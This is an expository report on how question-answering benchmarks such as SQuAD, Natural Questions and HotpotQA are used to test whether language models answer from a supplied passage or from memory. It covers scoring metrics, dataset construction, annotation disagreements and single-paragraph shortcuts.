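# Single-hop and multi-hop question-answering benchmarks as tests of faithfulness to a supplied passage

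## What faithfulness to a passage means and how it is tested

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to score a computer system. Many benchmarks also supply a context with each question, which is either one passage or several from different documents. Most of these datasets began as tests of reading comprehension. Language models now learn so much about the world in training that researchers also use these datasets to test whether an answer comes from the context or from that training. Two of the most common are Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The source of an answer matters in practice because many products pair a language model with a search component that fetches documents, and a firm that corrects its documents expects the answers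 to change with them.

An answer is faithful to a passage when the passage states it or it follows from the passage, whether or not it is true in the world. An answer is correct when it matches the reference answer, wherever the model got it. Memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what a model can state from training alone, with no passage supplied. Faithfulness and correctness can come apart in both directions, as the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" shows when the reference answer is Mary Shelley:

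| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The passage names Mary Shelley as the author. The model answers "Mary Shelley". | The passage gives only the year of publication. The model answers "Mary Shelley". |
| **Incorrect** | The passage names Bram Stoker as the author. The model answers "Bram Stoker". | The passage names Mary Shelley as the author. The model answers "Percy Shelley". |

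A response can also be only partly faithful. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user asking where the pop group One Direction is from. GPT-3.5 answered London, England, which matches the reference answer, but added Mullingar, which the supplied passage did not support. Human annotators in that study therefore labelled responses as fully, partially or not at all supported.

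Researchers disagree slightly about how broadly to define faithfulness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a pattern of behavior: the model answers when the context holds enough evidence and abstains, for example by responding "I don't know", when it does not. This wider definition rules out a model that always abstains, which would never make an unsupported claim but would be useless. This report uses the narrower meaning, in which faithfulness is a property of answers, and refers to abstention separately.

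AI researchers also use "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense, for whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that produced its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers that literature, in which studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether more capable models are more faithful. The benchmarks in this report concern only how an answer relates to its source text.

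### One step and two steps

A single-hop question is one that a single passage answers directly. A multi-hop question is meant to need two or more facts, usually from different documents, joined in a chain or a comparison. Three short passages, made up for the purpose, are enough to show both:

- "*Frankenstein* is a novel by Mary Shelley. It appeared in 1818."
- "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797."
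- "Bram Stoker, the author of *Dracula*, was born in Dublin in 1847."

"Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" is a single-hop question, and the *Frankenstein* passage settles it. "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" takes two steps:

*Frankenstein* → **Mary Shelley** → London

Mary Shelley is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one step to the next but is not named in the question. The *Frankenstein* and Shelley passages are gold passages, which contain the evidence. The Stoker passage is a distractor, which resembles the evidence but does not support the answer.

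Some questions require longer chains. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) discusses the question of when the battle of the birthplace of the performer of "III" started, which requires finding the performer, then the birthplace, then the date. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) counts one hop for each separate document the model draws on, however much it takes from that document. By that rule, a hard calculation within one passage is still a single hop, so the number of hops is only a rough guide to difficulty.

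Most tests of faithfulness supply the passages to the model. This is especially important for multi-hop questions, because a search engine has trouble finding a document about someone the question does not mention. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) reports that plain similarity search returned the full evidence for only 7% of the three-step questions in MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset. A system that does its own searching may therefore score low mainly because it did not find the evidence, rather than because it misread the passages it found.

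### Exact match, F1 and entailment

*SQuAD* (2016), which introduced an early single-passage dataset, scored answers in two ways that are still standard. Both start by stripping punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the"; current versions, such as the one in *BOS Summary* (2026), also ignore capital letters and extra spaces. Exact match is 1 if the response and the reference are then identical, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response:

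$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the response is "movement of the monsoon trough", which *SQuAD* gives as a typical mismatch between two human readers. Scoring ignores "the", so the response has four words, two of which are in the reference. This gives $P = 2/4$, $R = 2/2$, and $F_1 = 2(0.5)(1)/1.5 \approx 0.67$, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the response gets its highest score against any of them. Human readers reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on SQuAD's test questions, and most of their lost points came from extra or missing words like these.

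F1 can give partial credit to a wrong answer. "Percy Shelley" scores 0.5 against the reference "Mary Shelley", the same score that the correct answer "One Direction are from London, England" gets against the reference "London, England".

Both scores measure whether an answer is correct, without reference to the passage. They are evidence about faithfulness only when the experimenter has arranged the context so that a model would give one answer from reading it and a different answer from memory.

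Methods that compare a response with the passage itself often rely on textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a person who read the text would typically conclude that the statement is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797" entails "Mary Shelley was born in the eighteenth century", but the second statement does not entail the first.

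### Why a right answer proves little

Most language models can name the author of *Frankenstein* without a passage. If the passage is unaltered and the model answers "Mary Shelley", the answer is correct and the passage supports it, but the response doesn't show whether the model used the passage.

Models can answer many questions in the standard datasets without seeing the passage. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the questions alone, and GPT-4o still reached an exact match of 0.41 on HotpotQA and 0.27 on MuSiQue. With the documents in place, it scored 0.69 on HotpotQA, so memory could have supplied more than half of those right answers, though a model may know a fact and still take it from the passage. Some of the 0.41 is probably guesswork too, because HotpotQA includes comparison questions, and a random guess between two candidates is right half the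 time.

The problem also grows with model size. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models on Natural Questions and SQuAD and found that larger models were more accurate without a passage, while smaller models gained more from having one. The same benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of reading when it comes from a larger model.

Running the same questions with and without the evidence puts a bound on how much memory contributes. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) made this comparison with questions on Mexican regulations, a subject obscure enough that memory was little help. Models answered 97–100% correctly with the evidence and 16–36% without it, and no model got a question right without the evidence and wrong with it. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on the passages. For questions that a model could answer either way, the comparison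 can't show whether ituses the passage or its memory when given the evidence.

Researchers can test faithfulness to a passage in three ways. They can change facts in the passage so that it supports a different answer from the one the model remembers. They can remove the evidence, so that a model relying only on the passage has to abstain. Or they can check every statement in the response against the passage, without using the reference answer.

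None of these isolates memory perfectly, even with a single passage. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones, keeping the structure of each text and its questions. On questions that required some reasoning and whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Yet only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers on reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact. This is partly to be expected, since a text about invented people gives a model little to recall. But it does mean that familiar names help a model read, apart from any answer it has stored. The drop in accuracy on altered text therefore doesn't show how many answers came from memory, and one has to check what the wrong answers were.

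### What a second step changes

If "London" is changed to "Lisbon" in the Shelley passage, a faithful model answers "Lisbon" to the earlier question about the birthplace of *Frankenstein*'s author. If a model answers "London", its answer doesn't show whether it read who wrote the novel and recalled only her birthplace, or recalled both facts.

If we restore that passage and instead edit the first one to name Bram Stoker as the author of *Frankenstein*, the faithful answer becomes Dublin, and the Stoker passage changes from a distractor into evidence. A model that still answers London has overridden the text at the first step and followed it at the second. This is awkward to score because London is in the context, as Mary Shelley's birthplace, so a check for whether the answer occurs somewhere in the text would pass it.

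Removing only part of the evidence has the same problem. Without the *Frankenstein* passage, nothing in the context connects the novel to Mary Shelley, so a faithful model abstains. But a model can instead supply the author from its training data and find the city in the remaining text. Zhang and colleagues construct multi-hop cases of this type by replacing one key fact with an irrelevant one, and they call a correct answer under insufficient context "internal knowledge leakage". The term is reasonable for most such answers, but it would also cover a lucky guess between London and Dublin.

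Checking statements against the text is harder when the evidence is split between two passages. The *Frankenstein* and Shelley passages together entail that the author of *Frankenstein* was born in London, but neither does alone. A checker that compares the answer with one passage at a time will therefore reject it, even though it is faithful.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) found a related weakness in filters that judge each passage's relevance to a question separately. One of its HotpotQA examples asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The paragraph about the film is easy to spot because the question contains its title, but the answer is in a paragraph about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names. Over 543 questions of this form, an entailment-based filter scored only 0.605 at telling the answer-bearing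 paragraph from distractors, compared with 0.695 for the paragraph that supplies the bridge entity (Temple, in this example). On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A two-step answer can therefore go astray in more ways than a one-step answer:

- The model takes a wrong first step. It picks Bram Stoker as the author of *Frankenstein* and answers Dublin.
- The model gets the author right and fails at the second step, by misreading the birthplace or by stopping early and answering "Mary Shelley".
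- The model reads both facts correctly and joins them wrongly. Asked which author was born earlier, Shelley or Stoker, it finds 1797 and 1847 and names Stoker.
- The model reads one fact from the context and recalls the other. It answers London.
- The model skips the chain. It recalls the whole answer, or takes a shortcut such as picking the only city in a context that has no distractor. It answers London again.

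By the definition above, "Dublin" is an unfaithful answer because the passages do not support it. But the model reached it by making a mistake in using the text, not by answering from memory. On unaltered passages, such mistakes lower the score, while answers from memory raise it. A model that scores worse on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones may therefore rely on the text equally for both but reason poorly when a question requires two steps.

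Yadav and colleagues had people annotate the reasoning that models from early 2025 wrote out, to measure how often the whole chain was correct. A small model with 8 billion parameters followed a fully correct chain on 53% of two-step questions, 16% of three-step questions and 9% of four-step questions; larger models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately, but far fewer of its chains were fully correct, so models do sometimes reach the right answer in another way. The annotations cover only the reasoning the models wrote, which may not be how they reached their answers.

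Asking about each step separately is a cleaner way to locate the failure. If a model can answer "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "Where was Mary Shelley born?" from the same three passages but fails the combined question, it can read the facts but fails to combine them. Models also fail this way when they recall the facts from memory. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this failure, known as the compositionality gap, and cites evidence that a model can find the right bridge entity internally but not use it in its later layers.

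## Single-passage questions from annotators and search logs, 2016 to 2019

Single-hop tests of faithfulness often reuse one of two datasets. For SQuAD, paid workers wrote questions about a paragraph they could see. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started with queries that people had typed into Google, and annotators then looked for passages that answered them. Both methods aim for questions that one passage can answer. But a question written from a passage nearly always fits it, while a search query may fit it badly, and this affects what one can conclude from a model's wrong answer.

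### SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0

Pranav Rajpurkar and three colleagues at Stanford University built *SQuAD* from 536 Wikipedia articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 with the highest PageRank, a score based on the links pointing to a page. Online workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting each answer in the text, so every answer is a run of words from the paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 questions.

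People who write questions with a text in view tend to reuse its words. Workers were told not to do this, and the interface disabled copying and pasting, but some overlap remained. One question was "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The matching sentence begins "Current faculty include" and later includes "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington", so a program could find the answer by matching words. In a hand-labelled sample of 192 questions, 64.1% differed from the text in sentence structure and 33.3% relied on a synonym. Only 13.6% required a reader to combine sentences, and these still count as single-hop because the sentences are all in one paragraph.

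In this first version, every question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can pick the phrase that looks most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed this by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Workers had to write questions that referred to things in the paragraph and make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a careless reader would give the name of the Act.

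On the combined dataset, SQuAD 2.0, a system gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it abstains and none otherwise. Nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3, while the same design scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD. Human readers scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, by both models and people, exactly matched the planted ones. The researchers also checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 could be answered from the paragraph.

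Models soon became good at recognizing the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found that a leading system could tell them from answerable ones 94% of the time. A classifier that saw only the question was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the two systems suggests that a model has to compare the question with the paragraph to do well, as a test of faithfulness should require.

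### From search query to test question

Kwiatkowski and colleagues built Natural Questions in five steps:

1. They took queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short period. They kept those that fitted one of five patterns, such as "who" followed directly by a verb. The patterns let through most kinds of question except those beginning with "how to".
2. They ran each query through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. That page became the query's evidence document.
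3. An annotator read the query without seeing the page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion or clearly dependent on a false assumption.
4. If the query passed, the same annotator looked on the page for a "long answer": a single block, usually a paragraph, with enough information to infer the answer completely. If the page lacked the information, or scattered it over several blocks, the annotator marked "no answer".
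5. Within the long answer, the annotator marked a "short answer", which could be one or more names or phrases, or simply "yes" or "no". Some long answers have no short answer.

For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about Booth's appearance and the short answer is "jet-black". The query "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r" has only a long answer, because no single phrase would explain it. About 50 annotators labeled the queries, taking an average of 80 seconds on each.

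The dataset has 307,373 queries for training, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing. In the training data, annotators rejected 14% of queries at the third step and found no answer for another 37%. They marked a short answer for 35%, "yes" or "no" for 1%, and only a long answer for the remaining 13%. The researchers kept the 51% without an answer because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

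The fourth step makes Natural Questions a single-hop dataset. Search users sometimes ask questions that need several pieces of evidence, such as "how many states in india have at least one international border", but these count as unanswerable under the rule. When Asai and Choi examined 450 queries that every annotator had marked as unanswerable, 6% were of this kind and 38% were too vague or subjective to have a definite answer.

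### When annotators disagree

One annotator labeled each training query, and five labeled each development and test query. If at least two of the five marked a long answer, a model has to return one of the answers they marked; otherwise it has to return nothing. The same rule applies to short answers.

This rule leans toward answering. Suppose that a share $p$ of all annotators would find an answer on a given page. The chance that at least two out of five do so is

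$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4,$$

which passes one half when $p$ is about 0.31. A query can therefore count as answerable even though two thirds of annotators would say that the page does not answer it. A model that agrees with that majority and abstains loses the point.

Many of these disagreements are reasonable. Four experts who had prepared the annotation guidelines reviewed a sample of the marked answers and sorted them into three groups:

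| | Correct | Correct but debatable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Short answers | 51% | 33% | 16% |

One debatable case is the query "who was the first person to see earth from space". Its long answer describes Yuri Gagarin as the first human in outer space, but the experts pointed out that the text does not establish whether his spacecraft had a window. Most people would accept Gagarin as the answer, but a model that used only the passage might abstain.

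Annotators who agree on the facts may still mark different words. For the query "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", 25 annotators gave 11 distinct correct short answers, ranging from "lungs" to a description of the valve and arteries. Five of the 25 thought no short answer was adequate.

### The open-domain and MRQA versions

Later studies often use a trimmed version of Natural Questions. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made one for systems that search for their own evidence. They kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded the Wikipedia page. Anyone who uses this version to test faithfulness has to supply passages again, by running a search or going back to the original annotations.

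Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, made the other version for a competition that used 18 datasets converted to a common format. They also kept only questions with short answers, but supplied the long answer as the context. The result closely resembles SQuAD. Each question comes with one passage that contains the answer word for word, and the passages average 153 tokens.

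| Dataset | Text supplied | Questions | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | One paragraph | 107,785 | None |
| SQuAD 2.0 | One paragraph | 151,054 | 36% |
| Natural Questions | A whole Wikipedia page | 323,045 | About half |
| Open-domain version | None | 91,535 | None |
| MRQA version | The long answer | 116,907 | None |

These versions are very different tasks under the same name. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested one early system that had a short-answer F1 of 31.4 on the full development set. It reached 40.4 on questions known to have both a long and a short answer, and F1 rose to 57.7 when they also gave a reading model the right paragraph. A score on the MRQA version therefore doesn't measure two of the hardest parts of the original task, finding the paragraph and deciding whether to answer at all.

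### Questions from people who have not read the passage

The MRQA version looks like SQuAD, but its questions come from people who did not know the answer, so their wording overlaps less with the passage. Lee and colleagues compared a standard keyword search with a search system trained on questions and answers. Keyword search was good enough on SQuAD and a set of trivia questions, where the question writers knew the answers. On Natural Questions and two other datasets of genuine queries, the trained system beat it by 6 to 19 points of exact match. Searchers' questions are therefore a better test of whether a model understands the passage, because it can rely less on matching words.

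Searchers also ask ambiguous questions, because they don't know enough to be precise. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open-domain version. More than half of the development and test questions had more than one. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the general release on 16 November 2001.

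The figure of more than half probably overestimates how many questions are really ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" is not ambiguous under this definition, because the peak, state and country that annotators listed all describe the same place. They relabelled 1,679 questions from the *AmbigQA* data and found that 414, about a quarter, were ambiguous.

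A supplied passage sometimes removes a question's ambiguity. If the passage gives only the general release date of the *Harry Potter* film, a model that answers "4 November 2001" is unfaithful, even though the film did premiere that day. If the passage gives both dates, as the Wikipedia article does, either answer is faithful, but if the reference lists only one, the other will be marked wrong.

Other queries go out of date. The answer to "When does the new family guy season come out?" changed each year, so Min and colleagues told annotators to rewrite such questions around events before 2018. A model trained on later text may have learned the date of a newer season than the one in the passage. This knowledge conflict arises naturally, and the faithful answer is the older date.

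Some queries assume something that the page does not support. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found such assumptions in 30 of 100 unanswerable queries that began with words such as "who" or "what", and estimated that they explain about 21% of all the unanswerable queries in Natural Questions. Their example is "what is the stock symbol for mars candy", which has no answer because Mars is not a publicly traded company. Asai and Choi put only 3% of their unanswerable queries in a similar category. They counted assumptions that were false, while Kim and colleagues counted any that the page failed to confirm. The broader count is more relevant to faithfulness, which concerns what the text supports.

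Questions in the answerable part of the dataset can also contain false assumptions. One query is "When did they replace lead with graphite in pencils?" According to its gold passage, pencils never contained lead, and it is a misconception that pencil graphite is lead. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the model Flan-T5 received this passage and answered "1835". The annotators judged that the passage did not support the answer at all.

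The query passed the third step of annotation because annotators had not yet seen the page. Its assumption is a common mistake that can be noticed only by reading the passage. A faithful response would correct the question rather than supply a year. Flan-T5's answer is unfaithful and incorrect, but it is unclear whether the model recalled a date connected with pencils or made one up because the question asked "when".

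Standard scoring also handles the case poorly. The reference answer is "never contained the element lead". The response "They never did" is exactly what the passage implies, but it shares one word with the reference and gets an F1 of only 0.29. The response "1835" gets an F1 of 0. F1 therefore ranks the two correctly, but exact match gives both 0.

### Popular topics and repeated questions

Both datasets favor well-known subjects. SQuAD's articles came from the most heavily linked part of Wikipedia, and Natural Questions includes only queries that several people entered within a short time. Training data probably contains many passages about such subjects, so models are likely to remember the answers. That weakens tests on unaltered passages but helps tests on altered ones, because an altered passage can conflict with a model's memory only if the model remembers the original fact.

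Models may also have seen the questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues split the queries at random, and the training set contains 79% of the development set's Wikipedia pages. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 63.6% of test questions in the open-domain version had an answer that also occurred in the training set. Of the 1,000 test questions they checked by hand, 32.5% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

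They then scored several models that had trained on these questions. Two of them, T5-11B and BART, answered without any text, while Fusion-in-Decoder read 100 retrieved passages. The figures are exact match, in percent:

| Model | All test questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, no text | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no text | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
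| Fusion-in-Decoder, 100 passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

On test questions repeated from the training data, T5-11B did better with no text than Fusion-in-Decoder did with 100 passages, so correct answers to these questions are almost no evidence of whether a model reads the text it is given. When neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training, T5-11B fell to 9.4% and Fusion-in-Decoder to 34.5%, so having the text made a much bigger difference.

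The same problem affects general-purpose models if their training included the dataset. Flan-T5's training included both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Researchers usually can't tell whether a model was trained on a dataset if its developers don't publish the training data. They can still report results separately for questions with and without overlap, as *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) did for answers. But this only accounts for repetition within the dataset, and a model's training data may have included the same facts from anywhere on the web.

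### Incomplete references and inadequate passages

A response can also fail to match the reference when the model has read the passage correctly, so a mismatch alone is not evidence that the model ignored the passage. On the open-domain version's test set, any two annotators' answers match only 49.2% of the time on average. Ambiguous questions and differences in wording each account for much of this disagreement. Some questions ask for a list, such as all the states in the northeastern United States, while each reference answer contains only one state. Exact-match scoring would penalize a model that gave the full list.

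In other cases the gold passage does not determine the answer. Longpre and colleagues gave human readers between 80 and 100 unaltered examples from Natural Questions, and the readers highlighted the expected answer in 91% of them. A faithful model could therefore lose about nine points on these questions without relying on memory. A model that reads both equally well will also score differently on Natural Questions and a multi-hop dataset if one has more of these flawed passages than the other.

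### One passage to edit

Single-passage questions are practical to work with because the evidence is in one place, which makes up for some of these problems. A researcher can make the context support a different answer by replacing the original answer wherever it occurs in one short text, as Longpre and colleagues did with the MRQA version of Natural Questions. A researcher can also withhold the evidence by removing the passage. Neither change requires keeping several documents consistent with each other.

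The advantage depends on supplying the passage alone. A full Wikipedia page may state the same fact many times. For the query "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb", annotators of Natural Questions marked seven passages about tungsten filaments on the page about incandescent light bulbs. If a researcher changed "tungsten" in one of them and supplied the whole page, the other six would still support a model's answer of "tungsten".

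## Multi-document questions, their shortcuts and their repair, 2018 to 2022

Multi-hop datasets spread the evidence for each answer over two or more documents. Any test of faithfulness that reuses these datasets assumes that a model needs every document, but by 2019 researchers had found that one was often enough. Three datasets became standard in these years: HotpotQA, which crowdworkers wrote; 2WikiMultiHopQA, which a program generated from a database; and MuSiQue, which joins existing single-hop questions and filters out those with an obvious shortcut.

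Most of the models tested on these datasets at the time could answer only "yes", "no" or a run of words from the context, and their scores are now out of date. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, report that three current models average 81–89% on questions sampled from the datasets, but that the models still give most of their correct answers when a required piece of evidence is removed.

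### HotpotQA

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In pilot studies, workers could rarely think of a sensible multi-hop question about arbitrary paragraphs, so the researchers used Wikipedia's links to choose the pairs. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can serve as a bridge entity. For example, Radiohead's paragraph links to Thom Yorke, so a worker could ask when the band's singer was born. The researchers allowed only certain categories of page as bridges, because articles that link to the same country may have little else in common, and because workers found it hard to ask good questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol.

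Each worker saw both paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. About three quarters of the tasks asked for a bridge question. For the others, the researchers drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and asked for a comparison. They wanted some comparisons to have yes-or-no answers, because such questions are harder to answer from one paragraph. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden paragraph alone, but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both paragraphs.

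One of the bridge questions is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" It has two gold paragraphs:

- The paragraph about the Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, gives Buddy Hield as its most valuable player.
- The paragraph about Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings.

2015 Diamond Head Classic → **Buddy Hield** → Sacramento Kings

The question doesn't name Hield, so the intended route is to find him in the first paragraph and then look up his team in the second. Hield left the Kings in 2022, so a model relying on its training data may now name a different team, but the answer faithful to the paragraphs is still the Sacramento Kings.

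Yang and colleagues split HotpotQA's 112,779 questions by difficulty rather than at random. They put 18,089 into the training set because the workers who wrote them tended to write questions that one paragraph could answer. They then trained models on the remaining questions and moved the 56,814 that the models answered correctly and with confidence into the training set too. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from what was left, so they contain questions that were hard for a 2018 model. Natural Questions has a random split, so a model could score lower on HotpotQA partly because of this selection, regardless of how faithful it is to the passage.

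The researchers defined two settings. In the distractor setting, the model gets ten paragraphs in random order: the two gold paragraphs and the eight other Wikipedia paragraphs whose wording best matches the question. In the full-wiki setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Their own model reached a test-set F1 of 59.0 in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting, while crowdworkers reached 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Removing the distractors raised the model's F1 on the development set only from 58.3 to 63.6, so most of its errors came from failing to use the evidence, even when it had nothing else to read.

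Yang and colleagues also sorted 100 development and test questions by the reasoning they required. Of these, 42% needed a chain like the one through Hield, 27% needed a comparison, and 15% asked for something that fits two descriptions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". They judged that only 6% could be answered from just one of the two paragraphs.

### 2WikiMultiHopQA

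Crowdworkers are expensive, and nobody can be sure what route they had in mind. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated questions from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and an object. Two triples that share an entity make a chain:

*La La Land* → distributor → **Summit Entertainment** → founded by → Bernd Eichinger

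A program put such chains into question templates and took the opening summaries of the matching Wikipedia articles as gold paragraphs. It kept a chain only if the first summary mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second mentioned the answer. The dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions of four types:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" |
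| Comparison | 57,989 | "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" |
| Inference | 7,478 | "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" |

Bridge-comparison questions have four gold paragraphs, such as one for each of two films and one for each film's director. Inference questions rely on 28 rules, such as that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather. These questions look single-hop, so a reader has to work out that they take two steps.

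Each question comes with the triples behind it, so the intended reasoning steps are explicit, but the text doesn't always support them. The program checked whether a summary mentioned the answer, which a summary can do without stating the fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the sentence the program found describes her as "head of the Hrant Dink Foundation", which doesn't show that they were married. Ho and colleagues removed many such mismatches, but still found eight when they checked 100 training questions by hand.

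Such mismatches matter more when a benchmark is used to test faithfulness than when it is used to test reasoning. If the context doesn't establish the marriage, the benchmark gives no credit to a model that faithfully abstains, but rewards one that answers using knowledge of the marriage from its training.

### Answering from one paragraph

In 2019, two groups independently tested whether HotpotQA needs multi-hop reasoning by building models that could not do it. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, the model produced its best answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model scored 67.1 F1 on the development set, while the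 best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on the test set.

One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from the reserve's paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and then from the bonobo's paragraph that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

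People can do this too. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 on a sample of 200 bridge questions. Others, who saw the paragraph with the answer and the distractors but not the other gold paragraph, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough:

| Finding | Share of bridge questions |
|---|---|
| The reader needs both paragraphs | 27% |
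| One is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One is enough because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| The question asks for only one fact | 8% |
| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The question about the woman who played Corliss Archer belongs in the second row, because only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position. A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures is an example of redundancy. It adds two further descriptions of the man, which the reader can skip because the company had only one founder.

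By this count, one paragraph was enough for 69% of the bridge questions, compared with the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated for all types. The two groups were probably judging different things. A reader searching all of Wikipedia needs the reserve to know which animal the question means, but the reserve is unnecessary when only one of ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends on the context supplied with it. Dropping the distractors to save space, for instance, makes more of the questions answerable in one step.

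The model also needed surprisingly little of the question. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five tokens, starting at the question word, it still scored 52.1. It did badly only on comparison questions that needed both paragraphs, where its F1 of 54.5 was close to what guessing would give. Comparison questions are therefore harder to answer by a shortcut, although a guess is more likely to be right.

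Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, went further and scored every sentence separately. Their model had only to pick a sentence that contained the answer:

| Dataset | Random choice | Sentence-by-sentence model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 88.0% |
| WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop dataset | 6.5% | 66.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 57.2% |

Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures probably overstate how many questions a model can answer from a single sentence. One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model is supposed to connect the family to the Oberoi Group first. But the sentence that places the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a program can find it by matching them, as it can for many SQuAD questions.

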